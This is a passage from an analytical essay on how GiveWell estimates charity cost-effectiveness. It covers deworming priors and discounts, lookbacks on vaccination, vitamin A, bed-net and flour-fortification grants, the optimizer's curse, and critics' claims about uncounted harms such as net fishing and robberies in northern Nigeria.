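In 2015 GiveWell told donors that most of its staff thought deworming "more likely than not to have very little or no impact". Because of these doubts, staff multiplied the trial's effect by 1% to 2%, and still estimated that deworming was 5 to 10 times as good as giving cash. Using the middle of each range, taking the trial at face value would have made deworming about 500 times as good as cash (7.5 ÷ 0.015).

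A GiveWell staff member compared this to paying $1 for a chance to win $1,000 by drawing the ace of spades. The chance is 1 in 52, so the expected value is about $19, and the bet is a good one even though the player will almost certainly lose. Deworming may be less of a long shot than that, because the 1.5% combines the chance that there is no effect at all with the likelihood that any real effect is smaller now than it was in Busia. A 30% chance of a real effect, with the effect cut to a quarter for lighter infection and then to a fifth of that for everything else, also comes to 1.5%. One reader asked why anyone would start from a result that needed cutting by 98%. The staff member who replied agreed that such a large cut made the exercise "somewhat questionable", but thought an effect was plausible enough, and the pills cheap enough, to go ahead.

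Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, later set out the discount more formally in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* (2023). Averaged over the three follow-ups, income was about 11% higher in the group with more deworming. GiveWell's prior, the gain it would have expected without the trial, was about 1%. After seeing the trial, GiveWell raised its estimate to 1.4%, which is 13% of the measured gain.

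A rough calculation shows how a 1.4% gain can justify a grant. Suppose a treated child will earn $1,000 a year as an adult.

- A gain of 1.4% is $14 a year in the conditions of the trial. Where infection is four and a half times lighter, it is about $3.
- GiveWell assumed that the gain starts eight years after treatment and lasts 40 years. Discounted at its rate of 4% a year, that income is worth about $45 today.
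- The 2.4 extra years of pills cost between $1.20 and $2.40.

Each dollar therefore buys $19 to $37 of income, compared with about $1 if the donor gives cash. GiveWell made further deductions, and its 2022 estimates put the four deworming charities at about 10 to 21 times as cost-effective as giving cash.

The same calculation shows how much depends on the prior. The trial moved GiveWell's estimate only about 4% of the way from the 1% it had expected to the 11% that researchers measured. Someone who expected no effect and gave the trial the same weight would have arrived at about 0.4%. Each dollar would then buy only $5 to $11, before any of GiveWell's further deductions, and deworming would probably have missed the bar of 10 times cash that GiveWell was using in 2022. Cohen describes the prior as a rough analysis with several subjective judgements. GiveWell's decision therefore depended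 less on the disputed Kenyan data than either side of the worm wars might have supposed, and more on the prior, which few donors had heard of.

SoGive's *Red-Teaming GiveWell's Recommendation of Mass Deworming*, based on about 200 hours of outside review, also noted that healthier workers may get better jobs partly by taking them from other people, which would make some of the measured gain a transfer from those people. After accounting for this and making some smaller changes, SoGive cut its estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness to between 6 and 10 times that of giving cash.

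### The missing decline

In July 2022, McGuire and colleagues at the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on happiness, pointed out that GiveWell's model held the income gain from deworming constant for 40 years. In the survey data, the gain shrank from one follow-up to the next. They estimated a decline of about 12% a year, which reduced the total benefit by 60%. Deworm the World, run by Evidence Action, fell from 16.6 times as cost-effective as cash transfers to 6.8 times, and Sightsavers fell from 21.0 to 8.7. All four deworming charities ended up below GiveWell's bar for funding.

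GiveWell had known about the decline but had not publicly explained why it ignored it. In conversation, its staff said they expected children who learned more to earn more for the rest of their lives. They also said they had already cut the effect by 87%, which they thought was enough to allow for problems of this kind. McGuire and colleagues found this second reason suspect. They argued that if a general discount absorbs every specific error anyone finds, the answer comes from the analysts' beliefs and hardly depends on the data.

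Cohen replied within weeks that GiveWell had not given the issue enough weight. The 2023 revision then applied a separate discount to each follow-up:

| Years after treatment | Measured gain in income (approximate) | Share of it GiveWell accepts | GiveWell's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 7% | 1.6% |
| 15 | 19% | 8% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 7% | 19% | 1.3% |

The measured decline is steep, but GiveWell's estimates decline only slightly because it pulls each figure most of the way back to a prior of 1%. Cohen gave the declining and constant versions equal weight, which lowered the estimated value of deworming by 10%. Full weight on the decline would have lowered it by only about 19%. He had fair reasons for caution. Many participants were still at school in the first follow-up, and the researchers counted farm profits only from the second. He also found ten similar studies, of which three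 suggested that such gains shrink with age, two suggested that they grow, and five gave mixed results. In February 2023 the Happier Lives Institute accepted that a cut of 10% to 30% was more reasonable than the one it had proposed. It had been right that GiveWell left out the decline, and its complaint that the prior largely determines the result also applies to the revised model.

### Off the list, still funded

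On 17 August 2022, after about a year of revising its criteria, GiveWell removed four deworming programmes from its top charities: Deworm the World, SCI Foundation, Sightsavers and the END Fund. According to GiveWell's *Changes to our top charity criteria, and a new giving option*, a top charity now needed a high likelihood of significant impact, "as opposed to lower likelihood of enormous impact". Deworming did not meet that standard. GiveWell also removed GiveDirectly, whose cash transfers served as the benchmark, because the remaining charities did more good per dollar.

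When a reader congratulated GiveWell on changing its mind about the evidence, a staff member wrote back that it had not. Wenar's essay ties the removal to Cochrane's finding of no proven benefit, but GiveWell had been discussing Cochrane's results on its blog six years earlier, and its grants continued. They came from a new All Grants Fund for riskier projects and from other donors:

- In January 2023 Deworm the World received $2.5 million for India, as GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Deworm the World Initiative* (2023) records, and $5.2 million for other countries.
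- In May Sightsavers (2023) announced $16.9 million for Cameroon, Chad, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo.
- In March 2024 Deworm the World received another $4.4 million, described in GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Deworm the World* (2024).
- In April 2025 it received $1.4 million, for work in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan in 2027.

The last grant is largely an exit grant. GiveWell wrote that it intends to reduce its spending on deworming, which takes a lot of staff time for the small sums involved. In Kenya, the share of people surveyed who had soil-transmitted worms fell from about 32% in 2012 to 6% in 2021–22, so another round of pills would achieve little. GiveWell also found a weakness in its model, which assumed that without its money infection would be as common as before the programme began. That assumption probably overstates the value of continuing where worms are already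 rare, though nobody knows how fast they would return. Only the Nigerian programmes still look clearly worth funding, with an earlier estimate putting them at 11 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash transfers.

### What donors were told

The record supports a favourable view of GiveWell's decision to fund deworming. GiveWell published its doubts under a title that made them clear to donors, and it kept funding deworming after removing the "top charity" label in 2022. It also helped pay for the twenty-year follow-up, which could have ended the programme. Dan Stein, chief economist at the research firm IDinsight, told Green that the 2022 change was a long-overdue clarification, and that hardly anyone would call deworming a total waste of money.

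The less charitable reading is that GiveWell presented thin evidence as stronger than it was. GiveWell's *Deworm the World Initiative, Led By Evidence Action* (2013) told donors that deworming had "relatively strong evidence" behind it. The review of November 2016 used the same words, four months after the post with the frank title. By November 2021, GiveWell had changed the summary to cite strong evidence that the drugs reduce worms and "weaker evidence" that this improves lives. MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* went further. Guzey's *William MacAskill misrepresents the evidence underlying his key arguments* charges that MacAskill dismissed free textbooks because they did not raise test scores and left out that deworming had not raised them either.

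The grants were a reasonable bet if one accepts a prior of around 1%, because the pills cost so little. The label was a mistake, and GiveWell came close to admitting this when it explained why it changed it. After asking for feedback, it concluded that most donors use the list to find charities that are both high-impact and high-confidence. For nine years, the list had included a programme that most GiveWell staff thought would probably achieve little, and donors who looked only at the list could not have known this.

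Wenar's best-known complaint about deworming concerns the evidence for Deworm the World's influence on governments. Governments run the programmes and the charity advises them, so the charity's value depends on how much better they do with its help. Wenar wrote that GiveWell's "strongest piece of evidence" on this point was one conversation with a junior official, although the charity worked in five countries. GiveWell did use that phrase, in *Evidence Action's Deworm the World Initiative*, to describe a 2013 conversation with an officer in the Indian state of Rajasthan, who said that the charity had improved the quality of deworming there. But Wenar left out GiveWell's other evidence, such as the thousands of telephone calls the charity made to check on preparations. GiveWell had also told donors, in the summary at the top of its 2013 review, that its belief in the charity's influence rested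 mostly on conversations with officials.

In other respects the evidence was weaker than Wenar made it sound. Several of the charity's representatives were in the room during the Rajasthan interview, and another official on the same trip said that the state did not need their help. GiveWell did not pay for surveys of how many children were taking the pills before the charity began work, so its review of roughly $10 million of Indian grants, published in January 2026, had to rely on government figures. Those figures showed coverage rising from about 55% to 80% in three years, but nobody can say how much of that rise would have happened anyway. GiveWell's best guess was that the grants had done 8 times as much good as its benchmark, with a plausible range of 2 to 16, but it did not re-examine the income gains that the guess depends on. When its staff returned to India in September 2024 to ask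 officials what the charity contributed, the charity's staff were again present, partly to translate. GiveWell says it will consider bringing its own interpreters in future.

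## How accurate are the published estimates of lives saved?

GiveWell gave a wide range with its estimate for the Indian deworming grants. The figures for lives saved come from the same kind of model, but donors usually see them without a range. Since 2025 GiveWell has revisited some of those figures in its lookbacks, so readers can now see how far off they were.

GiveWell typically starts a lookback two or three years after making a grant. According to its *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, staff collect the charity's figures for spending and people reached, and talk to the charity and to others who know the programme. They also consider what GiveWell has since learned about the disease and about what would have happened without the money. Then they rerun the cost-effectiveness model and compare the result with the forecast. GiveWell had examined several of its failures before,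 but in July 2025, when it was 18 years old, a staff member told a reader that it had never formally evaluated its past grants until then.

Most lookbacks involve no count of deaths. In GiveWell's webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), Alex Cohen, whose team leads the reviews, pointed out that there was no new trial of the vaccination programme he was discussing and that GiveWell extrapolates from an older one. The figure from a lookback is a second estimate made with better inputs, and it can also be wrong.

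| Grant | Forecast | Later estimate | Cost per death averted, before and after | Multiple of benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, vaccination in Nigeria, $16.8 million | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 | $3,900, then $2,100 | 11, then 25 |
| Helen Keller Intl, vitamin A in Nigeria, $5.5 million spent | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 | $2,500, then $12,200 | 24, then 2 to 11 depending on the state |
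| Against Malaria Foundation, nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, $17.5 million | child deaths down by about 25% | about the same | no new figure | about the same, perhaps slightly higher |
| Fortify Health, iron in Indian flour, $8.2 million | mostly less anaemia, not fewer deaths | more people reached for less money | does not apply | 5, then 12 |

GiveWell published the costs per death for New Incentives. Those for vitamin A are the $5.5 million divided by each estimate of deaths.

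### Why the vaccination estimate doubled

New Incentives pays caregivers in northern Nigeria small sums to bring infants to clinics for their routine vaccinations. In its 2020 forecast, GiveWell expected each enrolled child to cost $38, so the grant would enrol about 440,000. It thought 67% of them would be vaccinated anyway, leaving about 146,000 extra children vaccinated. It estimated that an unvaccinated child had a 4.4% risk of dying before age five from a disease that vaccines prevent, and that vaccines would remove 57% of that risk. These figures give about 3,700 deaths averted, and further adjustments, mainly for deaths prevented later in life, raised the forecast to 4,300.

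In practice, New Incentives enrolled about 910,000 children at a cost of about $18 each. GiveWell thinks the cost fell because fixed costs were spread over more children, the charity found savings, and a weaker naira made dollars go further. It has not worked out how much each factor contributed, so it does not know whether the cost will rise again.

GiveWell changed several other inputs too. It now thinks 76% of the children would have been vaccinated anyway, up from about two-thirds. It raised the risk of death for an unvaccinated child to 6.1%, partly because it switched to estimates for individual states, whose reliability it has not checked. It also assumes that for every death vaccines prevent directly, they prevent another 0.75 indirectly, up from 0.5, though it says it is highly uncertain about this. Finally, it raised a group of supplementary adjustments from 1% to 24%, which alone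 accounts for nearly 1,500 of the 7,900 deaths.

The fall in cost is the best-supported part of the result, but it relies on New Incentives' own enrolment figures, the kind of data that proved unreliable for the chlorine dispensers. GiveWell estimates that about 11% of enrolments in 2023 were repeats, up from 5% in 2020, and allows for them in its cost per child. When it revised the page in October 2025, GiveWell had not yet fully reviewed the surveys that measure vaccination before and after New Incentives starts work in an area.

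GiveWell had also written down 21 forecasts about the programme, each with a probability, and judged 8 of them right. Such forecasts can be scored by averaging the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. GiveWell's forecasts score about 0.30, which is slightly worse than always answering 50%. The sample is small and some of the questions overlap, but a few of the misses are striking. For example, in February 2023 GiveWell gave a 75% chance that it would grant New Incentives at least $33.2 million by the end of May, but it granted $12.6 million.

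Cohen recalled that in 2020 the estimate for New Incentives was close to GiveWell's bar for funding. If it had been a little lower, GiveWell might have turned down what now looks like one of its best grants.

### Why the vitamin A estimate collapsed

Helen Keller Intl supports government campaigns that give vitamin A capsules to young children, and GiveWell funded its expansion into five more Nigerian states. The campaigns delivered about 11 million capsules in the first two years, as planned, at close to the planned cost. The estimate of lives saved fell because GiveWell revised its assumptions about the children.

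GiveWell had assumed that 25% of Nigerian children were short of vitamin A, and now thinks the figure is 10% to 18% in the states concerned. Together with lower estimates of measles and diarrhoea, this cut the programme's value by about 60%. GiveWell had also assumed that only 5% of children would get capsules without the charity's help, a rough guess it used for every country where it funded Helen Keller's programme. It now puts the share at about 45%, so the proportion of children who benefit from the programme drops from 95% to 55%, a cut of roughly 40%. Together, the two cuts leave 0.4 × 0.58, or about 23%, of the original value, and 23% of 2,200 deaths is about 500, close to the published 450.

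The new deficiency figure is also uncertain. It comes from a 2021 national survey that measured vitamin A in two ways. GiveWell researcher Stephan Guyenet said in a March 2026 podcast that 54% of young children were deficient by one measure and 1.2% by the other. GiveWell's working figure is about 14%. With the old figure of 25%, its 2024 model would have put the programme at 16 times the benchmark nationally instead of 9.

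The effect of the capsules is similarly uncertain. In eleven large trials, vitamin A cut young children's deaths by 19% on average, but most of the trials date from the 1980s and 1990s, when measles killed far more children. Two outside researchers found signs that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished, and correcting for this halved the estimated effect. Few health programmes have better trials behind them, yet for the places it models today GiveWell estimates a reduction of between 1% and 11%, with a median of 4%, about a fifth of the trial average.

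The changing estimates also affected the programs themselves. When GiveWell first calculated figures for individual states in 2022, Akwa Ibom and Ekiti fell below its funding bar, and Helen Keller left both soon after arriving. The charity reported that the state governments were unhappy and that fewer children got capsules afterwards. GiveWell now says it would probably have made a smaller grant without those two states, and it plans to rely less on the model alone when deciding whether to leave a place.

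### Nets, medicines and flour

GiveWell checked its modelled estimate for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo against survey data. Provinces there hold their net campaigns at different times, and a large household survey in 2023–24 asked mothers about their children's births and deaths. GiveWell linked each child's birth to the date of the nearest campaign and compared children who had fresh nets with children who did not. The nets had reduced the risk of death by about a quarter, close to the figure GiveWell had used when it made the grant. GiveWell also compared families living close together on either side of a provincial border.

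This is the best evidence in any of the lookbacks, because it concerns deaths in the country where the money went. But the campaign dates were not randomized, so provinces that were easier to reach or better run may have got nets sooner and lost fewer children anyway. GiveWell hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* said that GiveWell was still reviewing the results and meant to submit the work for peer review. The same survey data showed how fast the nets wear out. More than 80% of infants slept under one just after a campaign, about 50% did two years later, and about 20% were predicted to in the third year. GiveWell is now paying for more frequent campaigns in up to five provinces.

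Interviewers in five provinces also heard of nets turned into log rafts and of distributors who favoured people they knew. GiveWell thought these problems were about as common as it had already allowed for.

The results of a grant for pneumonia treatment in Tanzania also roughly matched the forecast, but this finding is much less certain. Results for Development, a non-profit, advised the government on supplying amoxicillin, an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. The share of clinics stocking it rose from about 48% to 90%. The government had already wanted to increase supply, and stocks of other medicines also rose, but more slowly. GiveWell takes the difference in pace as some evidence that the advice helped.

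Fortify Health, which helps Indian flour mills add iron to wheat flour, looks like a clear success. GiveWell funded it in 2021 at an estimated cost-effectiveness of about 5 times the benchmark, hoping it would grow. Fortify Health reports that it reached 28% more people than projected while spending 69% of its budget, and that the yearly cost per person fell from $0.86 to $0.26.

Part of the improvement came from changes in GiveWell's model. GiveWell had added benefits left out in 2021, such as fewer newborn deaths and a greater capacity for physical work. A survey by the research firm IDinsight had also found that people ate 132 grams of the flour a day, not 191, so each tonne fed about 45% more people than previously thought but gave each of them less iron. If the 2021 projection used the older figure, that change alone would account for the extra 28%, and the mills would have produced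 less flour than planned. The charity says it missed its production targets in two years. It still did well to grow so fast on less money than it had budgeted, but the step from 5 to 12 overstates how far it exceeded expectations.

### The error in the first lookbacks

When GiveWell published its New Incentives review on 9 July 2025, it estimated that all $120 million granted since 2020 had averted 27,000 deaths, compared with 17,000 under the original assumptions. GiveWell has since changed that headline. Nick Laing, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought 27,000 seemed high and spent 90 minutes checking it. GiveWell said that the programme had grown to 1.5 million children and that 81% of children would have been vaccinated anyway, which leaves 285,000 vaccinated because of the programme. For the estimate to be right, vaccines must have saved the lives of almost one in ten of those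 children, and Laing thought one in twenty was the highest believable rate.

Vicky, a research associate on GiveWell's vaccines team, replied that the 1.5 million was for 2023 alone. The grants would cover about 6.3 million children by the end of 2026, which on Laing's assumptions would make the upper limit about 60,000 deaths. Laing accepted this but pointed out that the larger number did not seem to be in the review.

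His objection was mistaken, but it prompted GiveWell to look again. Staff also noticed that New Incentives had just enrolled its five-millionth infant, fewer than they had estimated. On 21 July they found that they had calculated the cost per death averted from the costs expected when each grant was made, instead of the lower costs that followed. The corrected figure for the $120 million was about 45,000 deaths averted. GiveWell also decided that the headline had been misleading, because it included money not yet spent and infants not yet enrolled. The revised pages, announced in a notice dated 7 October (GiveWell, 2025), concentrate on the first $16.8 million. The cost error had made GiveWell's record look worse than it was, so wishful thinking does not explain it. But GiveWell's staff had missed it in a document meant to check GiveWell's figures.

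### What the multiples now mean

In 2024 GiveWell also reassessed GiveDirectly's cash transfers and concluded that they do three to four times as much good as it had thought. It kept its old estimate as the benchmark for rating programmes, so a programme rated at 10 times the benchmark is now only 2.5 to 3.3 times as good as cash. By the same conversion, the New Incentives grant is about 6 to 8 times as good as cash, and GiveWell's usual bar of 8 times the benchmark is 2 to 2.7 times as good. Vitamin A in Akwa Ibom, Ebonyi and Ekiti, at 2 to 3 times the benchmark, is no better than cash and may be worse.

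The revision does not change the ranking of the health programmes, because their cost-effectiveness estimates are all divided by the same number, and it does not affect the cost per death averted. But for years GiveWell told donors that its charities were at least ten times better than giving people cash, which was a large exaggeration by its own current figures.

### Why the best estimate on a list is usually too high

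Suppose ten programmes are each worth 5 times the benchmark, and an evaluator estimates each one with a typical error of 6, as likely to be too low as too high. The highest of the ten estimates will on average be about 14, because the programme at the top is the one that was most overestimated. A funder who picks it will probably find it less effective than estimated, though nobody did anything dishonest. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

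The remedy is the one GiveWell used for deworming, which is to pull each estimate back towards a prior, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose programmes of a certain type are worth 5 on average, with a spread (standard deviation) of 3. A new one gets an estimate of 16, with an error of 6. The weight the estimate deserves is the square of the spread divided by the sum of the two squares:

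9 / (9 + 36) = 0.2

The programme with an estimate of 16 has a corrected value of 5 + 0.2 × (16 − 5) = 7.2. A second programme has an estimate of 10 and an error of only 2. Its weight is 9 / (9 + 4), or about 0.69, so its corrected value is 5 + 0.69 × (10 − 5), or about 8.5. The second programme is the better choice despite its much lower estimate.

Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's other founder, made this argument in a 2011 post on its blog explaining why expected value estimates should not be taken literally. The weakness, as with deworming, is that somebody has to choose the 5 and the 3.

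Of the six grants described so far, including the one for dispensers, two did better than forecast, two did worse and two did about the same. However, the dispenser grant was by far the largest of the three that had a forecast of deaths averted. GiveWell expected those three grants to avert about 15,500 deaths in total, but the later figures, including the rough range worked out earlier for the dispensers, add up to about 12,000, roughly a quarter fewer. These are only a handful of grants, and GiveWell did not pick them at random.

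The optimizer's curse may be a growing problem because GiveWell now estimates cost-effectiveness state by state and sends money to the states with the best results. State figures for disease and cost are less reliable than national ones, so more of the states that look best will do so by chance. GiveWell estimates that its latest vitamin A grant is 25 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, which it attributes to choosing places more precisely. Its vitamin A lookback lists the optimizer's curse as something to investigate, and it plans to check its state figures against the views of health ministries and the charity. GiveWell has made a similar check at least once. Faller, one of its programme directors, described an area where the models showed many deaths from vaccine-preventable diseases, although good recent data showed that most children were vaccinated. GiveWell concluded that the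 models were probably wrong and did not fund the programme.

### Do the headline figures hide the doubt?

Wenar's story of the official in Rajasthan is part of a wider charge that the movement's public claims are much firmer than the fine print behind them. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), for example, MacAskill wrote that a $3,000 gift to the Clean Air Task Force, an American group that campaigns for clean-energy policy, would cut carbon dioxide emissions by an expected 3,000 tonnes a year. Nobody can run a trial of a lobbying campaign, so an analyst has to guess how likely a law was to pass without the group, how much credit the group deserves, and how far the technology will spread as a result. MacAskill did call the figure an expected one, but a general reader has no way of knowing how wide a range that word covers.

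GiveWell has a better record. In 2012 it told readers of its review of the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) not to take such estimates literally. It also publishes its spreadsheets, so outsiders can change the inputs and see the effect. *Concerns about AMF from GiveWell reading—Part 3* does this for nets, using a lower death rate and removing an upward adjustment for malaria's share of deaths. GiveWell's figures imply that nets avert 2.72 deaths for every 1,000 years of protection, and the critic's imply 0.98, which would nearly triple the cost of saving a life. Later evidence from the Congo favours GiveWell's side, at least in a country with that much malaria. The critic thanked GiveWell for publishing enough to make the recalculation possible.

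GiveWell gives donors less detail about uncertainty in its list of top charities than in its grant pages. The list gives one rounded cost per life saved for each programme, while the grant pages often give ranges for single inputs. For New Incentives in the state of Bauchi, for example, plausible values for how well vaccines work make the programme anywhere from 16 to 24 times as cost-effective as its benchmark. That range covers only the middle half of the possibilities for one input, so the uncertainty in the whole estimate must be wider.

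In its list of past mistakes, GiveWell (2024) says it began rating charities from zero to three stars in 2009 because people wanted a quick answer, and stopped in 2010 because the stars gave the wrong impression. It also admits that until June 2024 it had not fully allowed for people who get the same help from elsewhere, one of the faults that undermined the vitamin A estimate.

In the June 2026 webinar, Hassenfeld answered that the "spreadsheet approach to giving" is a fair but incomplete description, since GiveWell knows there is "massive uncertainty" around its numbers and also uses judgement. This is a reasonable defence of how GiveWell decides, but it does not explain why the front page has no range, which would take up only a few more characters. It is unfair to accuse GiveWell of hiding its doubts, because it has published more of them than most funders have of theirs. However, a donor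 who reads only the list will think the figures much more certain than GiveWell does.

### What outside critics have found

In its 2022 list of doubts, the Happier Lives Institute argued that GiveWell had overvalued bed nets. It said that the income studies came from places with more malaria than the places GiveWell funds, and that GiveWell had missed some of the evidence and underestimated the difference in benefits between women and men. The institute calculated that its main corrections together would lower the value of nets by 29%. These corrections all concern the money children earn later in life, so they would reduce the multiple of the benchmark but leave the estimate of $5,500 per life saved unchanged.

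They also thought GiveWell had overrated cash transfers by 38%, because recipients are richer than GiveWell assumed. Two years later, after considering much more evidence, GiveWell raised its estimate for cash transfers substantially.

The institute's biggest disagreement with GiveWell was over StrongMinds, a charity that offers group talking therapy to women with depression in Uganda and Zambia. In 80,000 Hours' *Elie Hassenfeld on two big-picture critiques of GiveWell's approach*, Hassenfeld explained that GiveWell converts every benefit into extra spending power or better health. The institute instead measures how satisfied people are with their lives. In 2022 it recommended StrongMinds, rating it about nine times as cost-effective as cash. GiveWell reviewed the evidence in 2023 and estimated a little over two times, mainly because it thought trials of therapy overstate the effect, the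 benefit fades sooner, and patients' families gain less than the institute had assumed.

The institute lowered its figure to just under four later that year. In 2024 Sarah Baird and colleagues published a trial of the same kind of therapy among teenage girls in Uganda and found only a modest fall in depression. The institute's next estimate was about five. The institute still rates StrongMinds well above cash, but its first figure was too high, and GiveWell's scepticism about the early trials was justified.

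GiveWell's 2022 contest for the best criticism of its work drew objections to both its method and its inputs. One of the winners, Noah Haber, argued that GiveWell paid too little attention to uncertainty. If it funds whatever clears a fixed bar on its best single estimate, it will favour programmes whose estimates happen to be too high. This is another example of the optimizer's curse. Another entry, *Cost effectiveness of iron fortification in India is lower*, argued that anaemia has many causes besides a lack of iron, including malaria, worms and other vitamin deficiencies, so iron in flour would prevent less of it than GiveWell believed. GiveWell agreed that it needed to do more work on whether the trial results apply to India. The Fortify Health lookback did not settle this, because IDinsight's survey measured how much flour people ate, not how much anaemia it prevented.

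GiveWell has recently started using AI models to criticise its research. Cohen said in June 2026 that the models had become much better at spotting possible flaws. GiveWell's staff also used an AI coding tool to analyse child deaths in the Congo and AI to process the interviews there, though they had to check a good deal of the work. AI criticism should catch mistakes like the one in the first New Incentives review, where the wrong costs went into a calculation. It would not have caught the mistake about the chlorine dispensers, because the error was not in the spreadsheet and someone had to test the water in the villages to find it.

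## Are the harms of funded programmes counted?

GiveWell's lookbacks compare estimates of the good a grant did. Staff who count vaccinated children and swallowed capsules will not usually learn whether the grant hurt someone who received nothing. Leif Wenar's 2024 essay in WIRED magazine focuses on harms that go uncounted in this way.

Wenar's argument grew partly out of his own experience. In 1998 he began building a website to show donors which charities save the most lives. On a trip to Bali he asked a group of exhausted young aid workers which charity that was, and one answered, "None of them." He dropped the website and spent a decade studying aid.

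1. A trial gives only a close-up view. Researchers see what nets or pills do for the people in the study, but outside money can have other effects. It may strengthen a local boss, free up cash in an oppressive government's budget, or let a state neglect health care because foreigners are paying for it.
2. Evaluators publish the benefits to recipients and leave out these side effects, although they put numbers on benefits that are just as hard to measure.
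3. The people who suffer the side effects are too poor to hold anyone accountable.
4. Donors who take credit for the lives they save must also accept blame for the deaths they cause. This is why Wenar opens by suggesting that readers ask effective altruists how many people they have killed.

Wenar wants GiveWell to publish an estimate of lives ended beside its estimate of lives saved. He does not conclude that aid fails, and compares it to medicine, where doctors prescribe drugs with known side effects. He had raised the subject of harms with GiveWell more than a dozen years earlier. Holden Karnofsky replied then that he was confident the benefits of well-run charities outweighed the harms, but agreed that it made sense to highlight harms.

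The fourth step uses MacAskill's own reasoning against him. He judges what donors achieve by comparing it with what would have happened without them, and that comparison has to count harms as well as benefits. If a programme averts 100 deaths and causes three, it has averted 97 on net, and an evaluator who reports 100 is mistaken.

Wenar's argument is weaker when it moves from causing a death to deserving blame for it. He says that MacAskill, who steered Sam Bankman-Fried into finance, should by his own theory demand to go to prison with him. But a driving instructor makes a difference to every crash a former pupil has, and we don't jail instructors for those crashes. MacAskill invited some of this confusion by comparing donors to someone who drags a child out of a burning building, which praises donors as well as counting the lives they save. Wenar also suggests that a mother in Malawi who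 hangs a net over her son has saved him herself. She deserves at least as much praise as the donor, but sharing the praise doesn't change the number of deaths.

### Nets used for fishing

In January 2015 the New York Times reported that people in parts of Africa were fishing with the insecticide-treated nets they had been given to protect them from malaria. The newspaper warned that fish stocks might run down, because the nets trapped more fish than ordinary fishing nets and the insecticide got into the water. GiveWell replied the following month in *Putting the problem of bed nets used for fishing in perspective*. It pointed out that the reporters had cited no study linking the nets to falling stocks, and only one study at all, in which about 90% of households in villages along Lake Tanganyika fished with bed nets. Madagascar's industrial shrimp catch had dropped from 8,652 tons in 2002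 to 3,143 in 2010, but GiveWell noted that the drop could have had other causes.

GiveWell also had surveys from the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), whose interviewers go into houses to check whether nets are hanging. They had found nets hanging in 80% to 90% of households six months after a distribution, and GiveWell concluded that the newspaper's concerns "largely don't apply" to AMF's nets. This was too confident, as AMF's later checks found only about 68% of nets hanging six to eleven months after distribution.

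A net that isn't over a bed isn't necessarily being used for fishing, and GiveWell already allows for unused nets when it estimates the benefit. So did the researchers who ran the trials. In a large Kenyan trial, about a third of the nets were not in use, and the researchers compared death rates in whole villages, including people who didn't use nets. Because they counted deaths from all causes, they would also have picked up deaths from hunger in the villages that received nets, but they would have missed hunger further along the shore or in later years.

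Wenar is right that researchers have published more on fishing with mosquito nets since 2015 and that GiveWell has included none of this work in its calculations. GiveWell has said only that it thinks the problem is unlikely to be widespread. The newer studies document that people fish with the nets and what they catch. At first, poor families eat more fish, and nobody appears to have measured whether fishing with the nets causes anyone to go hungry.

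In GiveWell's 2020 example from Guinea, about 206 of 1,001 nets went unused, and the others averted about one death. If all 206 had ended up in a river, the damage to fish would have had to cause about one death to cancel that benefit.

The economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2024), considered the harm from fishing with bed nets trivial beside the lives saved in *Wenar on why you shouldn't try to help poor people*. He had first treated such fishing as a far-fetched idea of Wenar's, but corrected the post after a reader sent him links to the research. He still called it a weak argument against a programme that has saved millions of lives, and added that, by Wenar's reasoning, giving people proper fishing nets could be even worse for the fish.

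The harm could be more serious in a few places. GiveWell wrote that poor waterside communities where few people sleep under nets might need a different approach to malaria. A reader, Daniel Gastfriend, suggested that AMF map such places in advance and monitor them more closely. GiveWell thought the idea reasonable but was unsure the benefits would justify the cost, and said it did not plan to push AMF to do this. A survey of a few dozen lakeside villages would have cost very little compared with the $276 million that GiveWell later granted for nets in the Congo, and could have shown whether the harm is small in such places too.

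### Armed robbery in northern Nigeria

New Incentives, which pays caregivers to have infants vaccinated, has to move cash through a region where armed gangs operate. Wenar found reports in GiveWell's review that armed men had attacked places where the charity kept its money. In one attack, a bandit looking for the money killed two people and kidnapped two children. This is the essay's strongest example, since effective altruists funded the programme and its cash attracted the killer. GiveWell left the two deaths out of its estimate.

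Counting the two killings by robbers would barely change the estimated benefit. GiveWell now estimates that its first $16.8 million for New Incentives averted 7,900 deaths, which is about 4,000 for each person killed. If robbers had killed 200 people, a hundred times as many as the reports describe, the benefit would fall by 2.5%.

Some undercounting is still likely, because GiveWell depends on what the charity tells it. GiveWell's *New Incentives* praises the charity for volunteering bad news even when it might hurt its rating. But a mother robbed on the way home from a clinic may have no reason to tell the charity. A separate profile, also titled *New Incentives*, notes that surveyors could not work in some local government areas for security reasons and that staff and caregivers face risks on the road.

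The exposure has also grown. *AMA* (Janumpalli, 2026), a question-and-answer session with the charity's founder, put the number of cash transfers at over 760,000 a month in 2025, against about 27,000 a month during the original trial. GiveWell's *New Incentives* (2024) reports that in April 2024 GiveWell approved an expansion into ten "higher risk" local government areas in states where few children were vaccinated. There is a good case for going where vaccination rates are lowest, but the expansion makes Wenar's request for an independent count of the attacks more reasonable.

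Wenar also cites evidence from the Philippines that aid can increase attacks by insurgents. Rebels there tried to sabotage a government aid programme because its success would have weakened their support. The movement did not fund that programme, but northern Nigeria also has insurgents, and a successful vaccination programme there might give them the same motive.

### The brick kiln in Cumilla

In January 2019 a truck loaded with coal hit a shed at a brick kiln in Cumilla, Bangladesh. The shed collapsed and killed 13 people who were sleeping inside. GiveWell reported that five of them came from households that had received No Lean Season's travel loans. Four of the five were between 15 and 17 years old.

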